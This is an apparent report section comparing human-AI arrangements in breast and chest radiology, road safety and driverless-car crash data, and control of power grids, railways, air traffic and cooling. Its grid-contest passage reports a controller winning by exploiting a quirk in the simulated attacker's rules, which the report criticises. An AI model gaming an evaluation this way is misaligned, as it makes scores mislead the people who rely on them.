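In Britain's National Health Service (NHS), two people read each breast scan, and researchers there have tested AI in place of the second reader. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used stored scans from 50,000 women at two centres, with 22 readers settling the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration. With AI as the second reader, sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) were no worse than with two human readers, within a 5% margin, and people had less to read.

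The arbiters rejected false alarms from the AI, but they also rejected some of its correct warnings about women whose cancers doctors found later, either between screening rounds or at the next one. A different kind of reader was most valuable for these cancers, so a programme that gives people the final decision can miss some of the cancers it installed the AI to find.

One arrangement in the GEMINI study, also in Britain, was designed to prevent this. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* describes how people first read every scan as usual, without seeing the AI's result. If they decided against a recall but the AI had flagged the scan, two or three senior readers looked again, with instructions to recall women even for subtle changes. The AI could add recalls but not cancel any, which protects women from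 its misses but saves no reading time.

### Advising radiologists or dividing the cases

None of the screening studies directly tested whether showing a radiologist the AI's answer works better than giving the case to the radiologist or the AI alone. Agarwal and colleagues tested this for chest X-rays, with 227 professional radiologists and 324 past cases from Stanford. In the four experimental conditions, radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Most read different patients' X-rays in each condition, while a smaller group read the same patients' X-rays in all four, at least two weeks apart. The pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists served as the correct answer.

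The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance. Access to the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's predictions helped when they ruled out a disease with high confidence and hurt when they were uncertain.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source:

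log-odds after seeing the AI = 0.88 × the radiologist's own log-odds + 0.26 × the AI's evidence

Someone who combined two independent sources perfectly would give both a weight of 1. If a radiologist starts at even odds and the AI's evidence should multiply those odds by ten, a weight of 1 on that evidence would raise her probability estimate to 91%, but a weight of 0.26 would raise it only to about 65%.

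Double counting, rather than this kind of caution, can make her less accurate than she was without the AI. She treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, though it is based on the same X-ray. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients, and a shadow on the image leads her to put the chance at 50%. The AI estimates 30%. Because that is above the usual rate, she raises her own estimate. But the AI has assessed the same shadow and given it less weight, which is a reason to lower it. The researchers estimate that radiologists who reasoned this way would move in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings.

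The researchers then calculated the best way to assign cases. For each AI prediction, they chose whichever of three options had the lowest total cost: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the AI. The total was

(cost of a missed diagnosis × expected decision loss) + cost of the radiologist's time

Decision loss counts each missed diagnosis as 1 and each false alarm as about half that. A radiologist's time cost $10 per patient, and the AI was free. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If it costs a great deal, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with sending every case to a radiologist, this division lowered the decision loss and saved $4.90 per patient.

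Delegation also did better than the AI alone, because radiologists were more accurate on the cases where the AI was unsure. So the same radiologists and AI that showed no average gain from advice could achieve synergy through delegation. This result was calculated from experimental data, and no hospital has put the approach into practice. Radiologists might work differently if they knew they were getting only the hard cases. The AI also had no access to clinical histories, which improved the radiologists' readings, so part of their advantage could disappear with a system that reads the whole record.

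If radiologists learned to combine the evidence correctly, far more cases would go to a radiologist working with the AI. Some evidence suggests that they adjust with experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lung as a hospital system introduced an AI tool. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust the AI, or they may have started deferring to it whether or not it was right. Follow-up scans don't settle the question. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, radiologists and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 54% of later scans taken within 30 days, but treatment could have dissolved some of the clots by then.

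### How much is left for people

Under the cost formula, a case goes to a radiologist only if the expected improvement is worth more than the radiologist's time. As the AI becomes reliable on more kinds of scan, fewer cases meet that condition, so radiologists have less to do even though delegation can produce synergy today.

The human share also depends on how much risk a programme accepts. MASAI and AITIC used the same software, Transpara 1.7, but their organisers chose to use it differently. A radiologist read every scan in MASAI, while most scans in AITIC were read only by the software.

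There is mixed evidence that better software can handle a wider range of scans. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of an AI model on past scans. The newer version gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, so a programme could clear low-scoring scans with less risk of missing such cancers. The figure for interval cancers hardly changed (44.5% compared with 45.0%). The paper suggests that AI working alone may be near its performance limit, since several systems perform about equally well, and that the remaining task is to find the best way to combine it with radiologists.

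A limit on how well AI can perform would not guarantee radiologists a permanent role, however, because they missed the interval cancers too, and some of those tumours may not have been visible at the time. Radiologists' role is more secure where the AI has not been shown to work. The Stockholm study excluded 2,763 women with breast implants because nobody had validated the AI for them, and until somebody does, radiologists will have to read their scans.

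## Road safety: supervised, assisted and driverless vehicles

A driver who disagrees with a car may have only a second or two to act, whereas a radiologist who disagrees with an AI can look at the scan again. So it matters a great deal on the road whether the person or the machine drives, and which one checks the other. In some cars a person drives and the machine corrects mistakes, in others the machine drives and a person watches, and a growing number of taxis have no human driver.

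### Cars that correct the driver

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if the car is about to hit something ahead and the driver hasn't reacted. The largest studies of it come from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. MITRE (2025), the non-profit that does the analysis, linked vehicle records with police data on 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. Cars with emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes, in which one car runs into the back of another. The reduction grew from 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% for 2021 to 2023, so the systems are improving.

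NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* also reports that front-to-rear crashes causing at least moderate injury fell by 55%, and by almost 60% in newer cars. A separate analysis using the recorded mileage of individual vehicles found a 50% reduction in all front-to-rear crashes, close to the 48% from the usual method. Pedestrians and cyclists have benefited much less. Cars with a version of the system designed to detect them had 9% fewer frontal crashes with people outside vehicles.

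This is augmentation, but nobody can test for synergy, since a braking system can't make the trip by itself.

The arrangement also gives the driver and the machine suitable jobs. The driver stays busy, while the machine monitors for the rare moment when the driver has missed something. It can do this for years without the boredom that would distract a person. It brakes without needing the driver's approval, so there is no human in the loop for that decision.

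### Drivers who watch the car

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Level 2 systems, such as Ford's BlueCruise, steer and control speed, but the driver must stay alert and ready to take over at any moment. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, describes two risks of these systems in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Watching is monotonous, so attention fades, and many drivers trust the technology too much.

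In 2024 the institute and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, compared Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation and found little evidence that it prevents crashes. By contrast, PARTS's *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury* reports significantly fewer injury crashes of the relevant kinds among cars with lane centring, which steers continuously to keep the car in its lane. But the PARTS data include only whether a car had the feature, not whether it was on at the time of the crash.

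NHTSA examined crashes that happened with Tesla's Autopilot running, in an investigation it closed in April 2024. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data to judge, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. Because the data cover only crashes, they don't show how often drivers prevented one by stepping in.

Five seconds is not always enough for a driver who has stopped paying attention to take back control. A car at 65 miles an hour travels nearly 150 metres in that time. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 people in a driving simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control on a motorway when nothing was urgent. Gold and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!"*, warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Those given five seconds acted sooner but generally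 made worse decisions.

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 made the problem widely known. An Uber test car with an operator behind the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it lost track of where she was heading. The operator had been looking at a phone until about a second before impact. The board blamed the operator's inattention and also faulted Uber for doing too little to prevent that inattention.

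The Volvo's own emergency braking could have helped, but Uber had disabled it while its test software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash. The braking system avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The person in the car failed to correct the test software, but the braking system probably would have succeeded if Uber had left it on.

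Trained operators can prevent some of the collisions an automated car would have on its own. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators ready to take over. The company counted 18 real collisions or minor contacts, and its simulations predicted another 29 if the operators had not taken over.

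But 29 contacts in 6.1 million miles is one every 210,000 miles, roughly what an American driver covers in 15 years. As the software improves, the moments when a watcher can help become even rarer. The watcher is like the reviewer who has to judge 1,000 cases to find eight mistakes, but has only seconds to spot each one and can't go back.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) comes closest to a three-way comparison of crash rates in San Francisco for human drivers, automated cars with a safety driver, and driverless cars. The cars with safety drivers crashed about as often per mile as human drivers did. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often, while Cruise's crashed much more often.

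So the answer depended on which company's software was driving. The comparison is also rough, because Waymo had driven only about a million driverless miles and Cruise about 750,000. The figure for cars with safety drivers also pooled several companies, which often use such cars to test unfinished software.

### What Waymo's own studies find

Waymo's taxis now operate at Level 4, which means they do all the driving under certain conditions with nobody supervising from inside the car. Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues published the newest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, *Do time of day and day of week matter*. It covers 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

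To compare Waymo fairly with human drivers, the researchers weighted human crash rates to match the places, days and hours in which Waymo drove. They calculated those rates from each area's police-reported crashes and total mileage for 2023, using detailed traffic counts to estimate when and where people had driven those miles.

Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were two to five times the average on weekdays and up to six times the average at weekends. Waymo's fleet does four times as large a share of its driving overnight as the average person does, according to the company's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026). People who drove Waymo's mix of places and hours would have had 1.41 to 1.71 times as many crashes per mile as the general population.

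| Crashes involving | Waymo compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | −82% | −77% to −88% |
| An airbag deployment | −86% | −80% to −93% |
| A serious or fatal injury | −90% | −78% to −100% |

Waymo's public safety data cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, now including Atlanta. Waymo matches the human-driver benchmark by location but not by time of day, and leaves out freeways. The table compares the number of injury crashes of each main type that Waymo had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

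| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Two vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

An earlier peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and also found a 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%.

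All these comparisons are with the average driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and whose car may be 15 years old. The best human-machine team on the road is a sober, attentive person in a new car with emergency braking. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

A study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, offers a partial comparison between driverless cars and assisted drivers. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which usually have better safety features, it had 86% and 90% fewer. People who buy new cars may differ from other drivers, and the study doesn't isolate the effect of driver assistance, but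 Waymo's lead over these partly assisted drivers is very large.

### What independent researchers find

IIHS used the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA. Its researchers first removed duplicates, crashes on private land and crashes in which the automation was off. Because companies report scrapes that most people would never mention to the police, the researchers then judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported.

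Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Human drivers in the same places would have had about 200 over that distance, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost exactly the company's own figure.

The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) notes that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police.

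The study still relies on Waymo's own mileage figures and crash accounts. No other company publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. It covers every operator but can't show who crashes more often. Driverless cars had relatively few single-vehicle crashes and relatively few crashes while turning across another vehicle's path. In the more serious front-to-rear crashes, the driverless car hit the vehicle in front only about an eighth as often as expected for a human driver. This helps explain why front-to-rear crashes are the type that has fallen least for Waymo, since a car can do little about a driver who hits it from behind.

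Jang also found a bias in the injury figures. About half of the driverless cars in crashes were empty, so they had no occupants who could be hurt. Injuries occurred in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, and in 44% of those where the driverless car had passengers, compared with 66% of comparable human crashes. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap. They can't explain the fall in airbag deployments, because Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

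These results are weak evidence about driverless cars in general. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, 2026). It passed 6 of 14 tests of basic competence and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Analysts also object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026).

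### How many miles prove that a fleet saves lives

Deaths are so rare that even a very large fleet takes years to produce useful evidence about them. Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has a death rate of r per mile, the chance that it drives M miles without a death is

P(no deaths) = e^(−rM)

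To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, we need a distance over which a fleet with the human rate would have only a 5% chance of no deaths:

M = ln(20) / r = 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Drivers with the average death rate would cause about three deaths over 275 million miles. Even a fleet twice as safe as people would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death.

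Researchers can compare automated cars with human drivers much sooner if they count less serious crashes too. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) cites an older estimate that a car would need to drive 725,000 miles without any crash, or 300 million without a fatal one, to show with 99% confidence that it did better than people. The fatal-crash figure must have been based on a death rate higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, which would require about 420 million miles at the same confidence level.

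Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026 and adds millions every week, so it will have passed 275 million in July. But in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Nobody blames the Waymo, but the death still counts because the human death rate also includes crashes in which a driver did nothing wrong. One death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and a second would raise it to about 580 million.

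Those figures assume that the national average is the right benchmark. Waymo found that drivers on surface streets in Memphis were in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston. The national average was about three times Boston's rate and a third of Memphis's, so a fleet would need about 825 million miles without a death in Boston and about 90 million in Memphis. The national rate also divides deaths by the miles of every vehicle. A fatal collision between two cars counts once in that rate, but it counts in full against a fleet if either car belongs to it, which makes the fleet look worse than it is.

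Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't yet driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths, and reports them together with serious injuries. Its figures imply about three crashes involving death or serious injury, where human drivers would have had about 58. The cars therefore probably prevent deaths too, though the count of three may rise because Waymo classes a crash as "unknown" if it can't obtain the police report in time.

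### Closed lanes, police officers and school buses

The crash record looks excellent, but most of the problems in 2026 were failures to follow traffic rules, few of which led to crashes. In June, Waymo recalled thousands of cars after several drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

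The problem came back, and in November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from state freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department said that three cars had entered restricted construction zones and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was deliberately slowing traffic. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Days later Waymo issued two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for cars that failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recalls covered the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, although another report gave 3,871. Waymo said that the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries.

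Waymo's problems with school buses have been harder to fix. American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, and Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars sometimes didn't. Wilson (2026) reports in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* that violations continued. NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 6 November 2026. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had fully installed the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

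Proponents of human-machine teams would expect these failures. An officer's hand signal is a convention, and a new lane closure may be missing from the car's map, but most people would understand either at once. Few such failures appear in the crash statistics, because luck and other drivers' caution can prevent a collision, and because Waymo's benchmark excludes the freeways where the closed lanes were.

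Human drivers also pass stopped school buses and mistakenly drive into roadworks, and no one has published rates that would show whether Waymo's cars do so more often per mile. Putting a person in the driver's seat to supervise may not be the best remedy, because people are bad at monitoring automated driving. A construction company could instead send the location of a closed lane directly to the cars.

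### Remote assistants

When a driverless Waymo taxi encounters something unusual, it can contact a remote human assistant, who views its camera feeds and supplies information, such as which lane is open. The software keeps driving the car. Waymo credits this system with helping it expand safely and cites an outside audit of it.

Waymo's safety data don't include how often its cars send requests for human help. Kyle Vogt, then the head of Cruise, wrote in November 2023 that people were assisting Cruise's cars 2% to 4% of the time. That figure is for Cruise's software three years ago, and Waymo's figure could be very different.

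A trip involves a human-machine team when a remote assistant helps the car, but is fully automated when the car completes it without requesting help. The service as a whole is a form of delegation in which the software selects which situations to refer to a person.

Companies report driverless trips differently. Jang notes that Waymo's crash reports list no operator for these trips, while Cruise's listed a remote one, who might have been steering the car. Counting only crashes with no listed operator as driverless leaves 456 to study, almost all of them Waymo's. Including those with a remote operator raises the number to 576.

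The published crash rates mix trips with and without remote assistance, so they describe AI with occasional human help. That help probably explains little of the difference in crashes. When someone steps out from behind a van, the car has to brake before a remote assistant could respond. Assistants are more useful when a car has stopped and can't continue on its own, so without them, blocked streets would probably be a bigger problem for the service than collisions.

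Remote assistants can help only when the software flags that it is uncertain. If a car fails to detect that a lane is closed, it won't request help, so a remote assistant can't correct the mistake. A person in the driver's seat could, if they were paying attention.

### Streets, speed limits and enforcement

Road safety depends on more than who is driving. People drive in both Memphis and Boston, yet the cities' fatal crash rates differ 8.4-fold. That is a larger gap than the roughly sixfold difference in injury crashes between human drivers and Waymo, although fatal and injury crashes are different outcomes. Some of the gap between the cities must come from drinking, speeding and older cars, but street design, speed limits and policing probably explain much of the rest, and no single driver or company controls those.

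A town that wants slower traffic needs engineers to redesign the street, a council to pay for it, police or cameras to enforce the limit, and residents who will accept all three. Driverless fleets could help, since Waymo designs its cars to keep to the limit, which also slows the drivers behind them. Fleets could also change how much people travel. If each driverless mile replaced a mile that a person would have driven, total mileage would have to grow more than fivefold before injury crashes increased. But if the passengers would otherwise have taken a train, every crash is an additional one, which a per-mile crash rate doesn't measure.

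AI contributes less to planning. Software can count near misses in video from a junction, so engineers can learn that it is dangerous before anyone gets hurt. Google's Green Light project suggests new traffic signal timings, which a city's engineers can accept or reject, though it aims mainly to reduce stopping and emissions. In New South Wales, software picks out photographs that seem to show a driver holding a phone, and a person checks them before the state issues a fine. People make the final decision in all of these uses, and none provides a comparison with software that acts alone.

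Zheng and colleagues (2023) made this kind of comparison for town planning in *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning*. They trained an AI to lay out roads and land uses, and it beat human experts on measurable goals such as access to services. They also tried a joint method in which people set the overall concept and the AI worked out the details, which produced more efficient plans in far less time than people needed alone. But the goals did not include reducing crashes, and the researchers chose both the goals and how to score them, which is the part of planning that residents argue about most.

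No study seems to have compared injuries on streets planned by software alone with injuries on streets planned by engineers and software together. Such a study would be difficult to run because serious crashes at any one junction are rare. Researchers would have to randomly assign hundreds of junctions to engineers, software or both, then either wait several years for enough crashes or count near misses instead.

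## Infrastructure: power grids, air traffic and other networks

A fault in a power grid can black out a whole region. When a line carries too much power for too long, protective equipment disconnects it. The power then moves to other lines, which may overload and disconnect in turn. Railways have a milder version of this problem, because one late train can delay others across the network.

The worst events on these networks are rare, so neither people nor software get much practice with them. Physical limits also rule out many remedies, since a power station can change its output only so fast. Several people with different duties often share control. An air traffic controller, for example, has to hand each aircraft to the next controller at an agreed place and height. Nobody can learn by trial and error on the real system. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020)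 describes Grid2Op, a simulator researchers built so that AI could practise off the physical grid.

Running a power grid is less open-ended than planning a city's hospitals because the main goal is clear and the possible actions are known, though there are far too many to try them all. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) gives an upper limit of 2^532 layouts for a test grid with 186 lines. Grid control resembles Go in these ways, but real faults can have causes that a simulator leaves out.

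### Relieving an overloaded line

Electricity spreads over every available path. Suppose a power station sends 150 megawatts to a city by two routes. The short route takes two thirds of the power, or 100 megawatts, but can safely carry only 90. The long route takes the other 50 and can carry 80. If the short line disconnects, the long one carries

new flow = old flow + L × flow on the lost line = 50 + 1 × 100 = 150 megawatts

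Here L is the share of the lost line's power that moves to the remaining line, which is 1 because there is no other route. The long line now carries almost twice its limit, so it soon disconnects too, and the city loses power.

An operator who acts in time has two main remedies. One is redispatch, which means paying the distant power station to produce less and one inside the city to produce more. Moving 15 megawatts of production would lower the flows to 90 and 45 megawatts. The other is switching, which changes how lines connect inside a substation and therefore which paths the power can take. If switching left 55% of the power on the short route, the flows would be 82.5 and 67.5 megawatts, both within the limits, and no power station would have to change its output.

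Switching is much cheaper, but a change at one substation can shift flows far away, so good switching actions are hard to find. Grid operators still make very little use of switching, according to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025).

### Contests on simulated grids

The French grid operator RTE started the Learning to Run a Power Network contests, which took place every year from 2019 to 2023, according to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026). Entrants wrote agents that controlled a simulated grid with no human help. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 contest, in which an agent had to supply every customer for a simulated week, making a decision every five minutes. An agent that did nothing scored 0, completing the week earned 80 points, and lower running costs could earn up to 20 more.

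In one track, an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the other, the grid had mixes of wind, solar and other power that the agents had not trained on. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu, which had no background in power systems, won both tracks with average scores of 59 and 51. The runner-up in the second track scored 49 without any machine learning by simulating moves from a list of 200 useful switches.

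Every agent failed to complete the same nine of the 24 test weeks with the opponent, almost all of them in winter, when demand is high. Every agent also failed the same seven of the 24 weeks with unfamiliar power mixes, and all seven had a high share of renewable energy. Some of the failed weeks may have been impossible for anyone to complete. No agent earned any of the points for lower costs. Marot and colleagues call the winner's play superhuman, but the contest ranked only software, so its scores can't show how experienced operators would have done in the same weeks.

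A 2026 contest used a grid with 118 substations and tougher rules. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) report in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* that their controller completed 189 of the 208 final test weeks, again without a learned decision rule. The controller proposes switches and changes in production, simulates the next ten minutes for each, and picks the one with the best result. They also ran versions of it on 764 other simulated weeks.

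| Controller | Weeks completed, out of 764 |
|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 |
| Full controller without a standard optimiser | 631 |
| Does nothing | 152 |
| Only reconnects lines | 92 |
| Standard optimiser alone | 70 |

The optimiser, which calculates changes to production and storage, did worse alone than doing nothing, mostly because its requests exceeded power stations' physical limits. Yet the full controller completed 75 fewer weeks without it. The full controller could benefit from the optimiser's unreliable proposals because it simulated each one before acting on it. Proponents of human-machine teams usually assign that checking to a person, but software can do at least part of it where a good simulator exists.

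Some of the controller's success came from a quirk in the rules. The simulated attacker did not attack a region if any line it could target there was already out of service, so the controller kept one such line disconnected in each region. When Krame Kadurha and colleagues turned this trick off, the number of attacks rose from 62 to 2,378, though completed weeks fell only from 706 to 679. On a real grid, the trick would waste spare capacity, and an attacker could choose another line. An engineer would see this immediately, and the engineers who designed the trick did so to win a contest. The controller could not detect that the rule was artificial.

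### Advice in real control rooms

AI4REALNET, the European research project behind the 2026 contest, covers electricity, railways and air traffic control. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, set out its three ways of sharing control:

- AI advises. It gathers information and may suggest options, and the operator carries out every action.
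- AI and operators work jointly. Both can observe, decide and act, and each learns from watching the other.
- AI controls. It performs self-contained tasks without approval, while an operator chooses which tasks to combine and can step in if something fails.

Even the last of these keeps an operator in charge of the overall job, so it is closer to delegation than to full automation of the network.

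GridOptions, the project's main example from a working control room, uses only the first. The tool, from the Dutch grid operator TenneT, looks up to 24 hours ahead and offers operators several plans for preventing overloads. It lists the pros and cons of each plan and leaves the choice to them. The designers hope this will make operators less likely to follow bad advice or ignore good advice, both of which happened when dermatologists received a single answer from an AI. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* reports that GridOptions has shown that even simple switching plans could reduce line congestion by 10% to 20%. That figure measures the benefit of switching and doesn't show whether operators choose better plans than the tool would alone.

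German railways are testing a similar arrangement. Software could already detect when two trains were about to get in each other's way, but dispatchers relied on experience to resolve the conflict. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes a pilot in which software also recommends a solution, mainly to help when many conflicts arise at once. The recommendations appear on a separate display beside the main control system. Research on automatic dispatching is still at the simulation stage. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (2026) trains agents to reschedule trains in a simulator called Flatland, where a poor decision can leave trains blocking each other for the rest of the run.

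AI4REALNET could eventually produce the missing comparison, because it has the simulators, the agents and access to operators. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's official report for the year to September 2025, lists 62 performance measures, 12 test scenarios and procedures for measuring operators' workload and trust, but gives no results from operators.

### Air traffic control exams

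Air traffic controllers still make their decisions themselves. Their software predicts flight paths and warns of possible conflicts, but doesn't suggest how to resolve them. In Project Bluebird, the British air traffic service NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter are testing whether AI could make these decisions. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes the simulation of British airspace they built from historical and live NATS data.

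Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, gave two agents part of the exam that NATS trainees take after a five-month basic course. Hawk follows rules drawn from expert interviews and training materials, while Falcon searches for the most efficient safe path for each aircraft. Each agent controlled traffic in three half-hour exercises it had not seen before. NATS instructors graded the exercises, and a certified assessor then decided whether the agent met the required standard.

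| | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Controlling | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Planning | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Coordination with other sectors | Pass | Fail | Pass |

A trainee must pass every part, so neither agent would have passed the course. The exercises also left out radio conversations with pilots.

In the August test, Hawk always kept aircraft the required distance apart, which is five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. It still failed on safety because it gave one unsafe instruction and six times did not ensure that the aircraft would stay apart. A plan that works only if everything goes as predicted is unacceptable, even if the aircraft do stay apart. For example, when one aircraft needs to climb through the path of another, trainees learn to stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other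 aircraft until the two have passed, so that they stay apart even if a pilot responds late or the wind changes.

Hawk would have received full marks on an automatic score that counted only how often aircraft came too close to each other. The instructors contributed a better standard, and after their comments in January the developers changed Hawk to spot conflicts earlier and plan better. This is strong evidence for involving experts in designing and testing such systems. It doesn't show that a controller should approve each instruction, because Carvell and colleagues tested the agents without pairing them with controllers.

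Leyli-abadi and colleagues write that the main limit on how many aircraft can use an airspace is how many its controllers can monitor. If controllers must approve every instruction and check each one as carefully as before, the airspace can't take many more flights, however good the AI becomes.

### From recommending settings to controlling them

Google first used an AI to recommend cooling settings for its data centres, which staff then applied. In 2018 it let the AI apply them directly. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported average cooling-energy savings of about 30%. Staff defined the safety limits, the local control system checked each instruction against them, and staff could turn the AI off at any time.

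Data-centre cooling also leaves room for some trial and error that is not possible on a power grid. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a controller that made random changes, within safe limits, to the fans and water valves in a large data centre to learn how they affect temperatures and airflow.

DeepMind and Google worked with Trane Technologies, which provides building-management systems, on live tests of AI-controlled cooling at two sites. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9% at one and 13% at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the sites as a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building, and explains that the AI had to respect two kinds of limit. Limits on its own actions, such as the lowest permitted water temperature, are easy to enforce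 because the software can block any action that would break them. Enforcing limits on later sensor readings, such as the temperature of a room in an hour's time, depends on predictions that may be wrong.

These results are good evidence for automating routine cooling. They don't isolate the effect of removing human approval, since none of them compares the AI acting alone with staff reviewing the same AI's settings. Mistakes in cooling are also easier to correct than mistakes on a power grid. A building warms up slowly and staff can return to the old controls, while a grid operator may have no time to undo an error.

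### Official guidance and emergencies

Government agencies are cautious about giving AI direct control of physical equipment. In 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, led by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. This nonbinding guidance advises companies that run power stations, water works and similar facilities to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. It adds that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there.

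Several of its reasons concern the AI's reliability. A model can become less accurate as equipment or production changes, and a language model can produce a plausible but false reading. Attackers can manipulate the data or the model. Engineers may struggle to find out why an AI made a bad decision, so repairs take longer. When one automatic action quickly sets off another, a single error can cause a series of failures.

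CISA also describes ways human oversight can fail. Problems can grow before an operator notices them, false alarms distract people, and operators who rely on AI can lose the skills they need when the AI fails. Drivers who supervise partly automated cars have similar difficulties. CISA therefore recommends practice in manual operation, independent sensors to check the AI, and a way to return to manual control or conventional automation. The last option is important because the backup need not be a person. In Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, it could have been the car's ordinary emergency braking.

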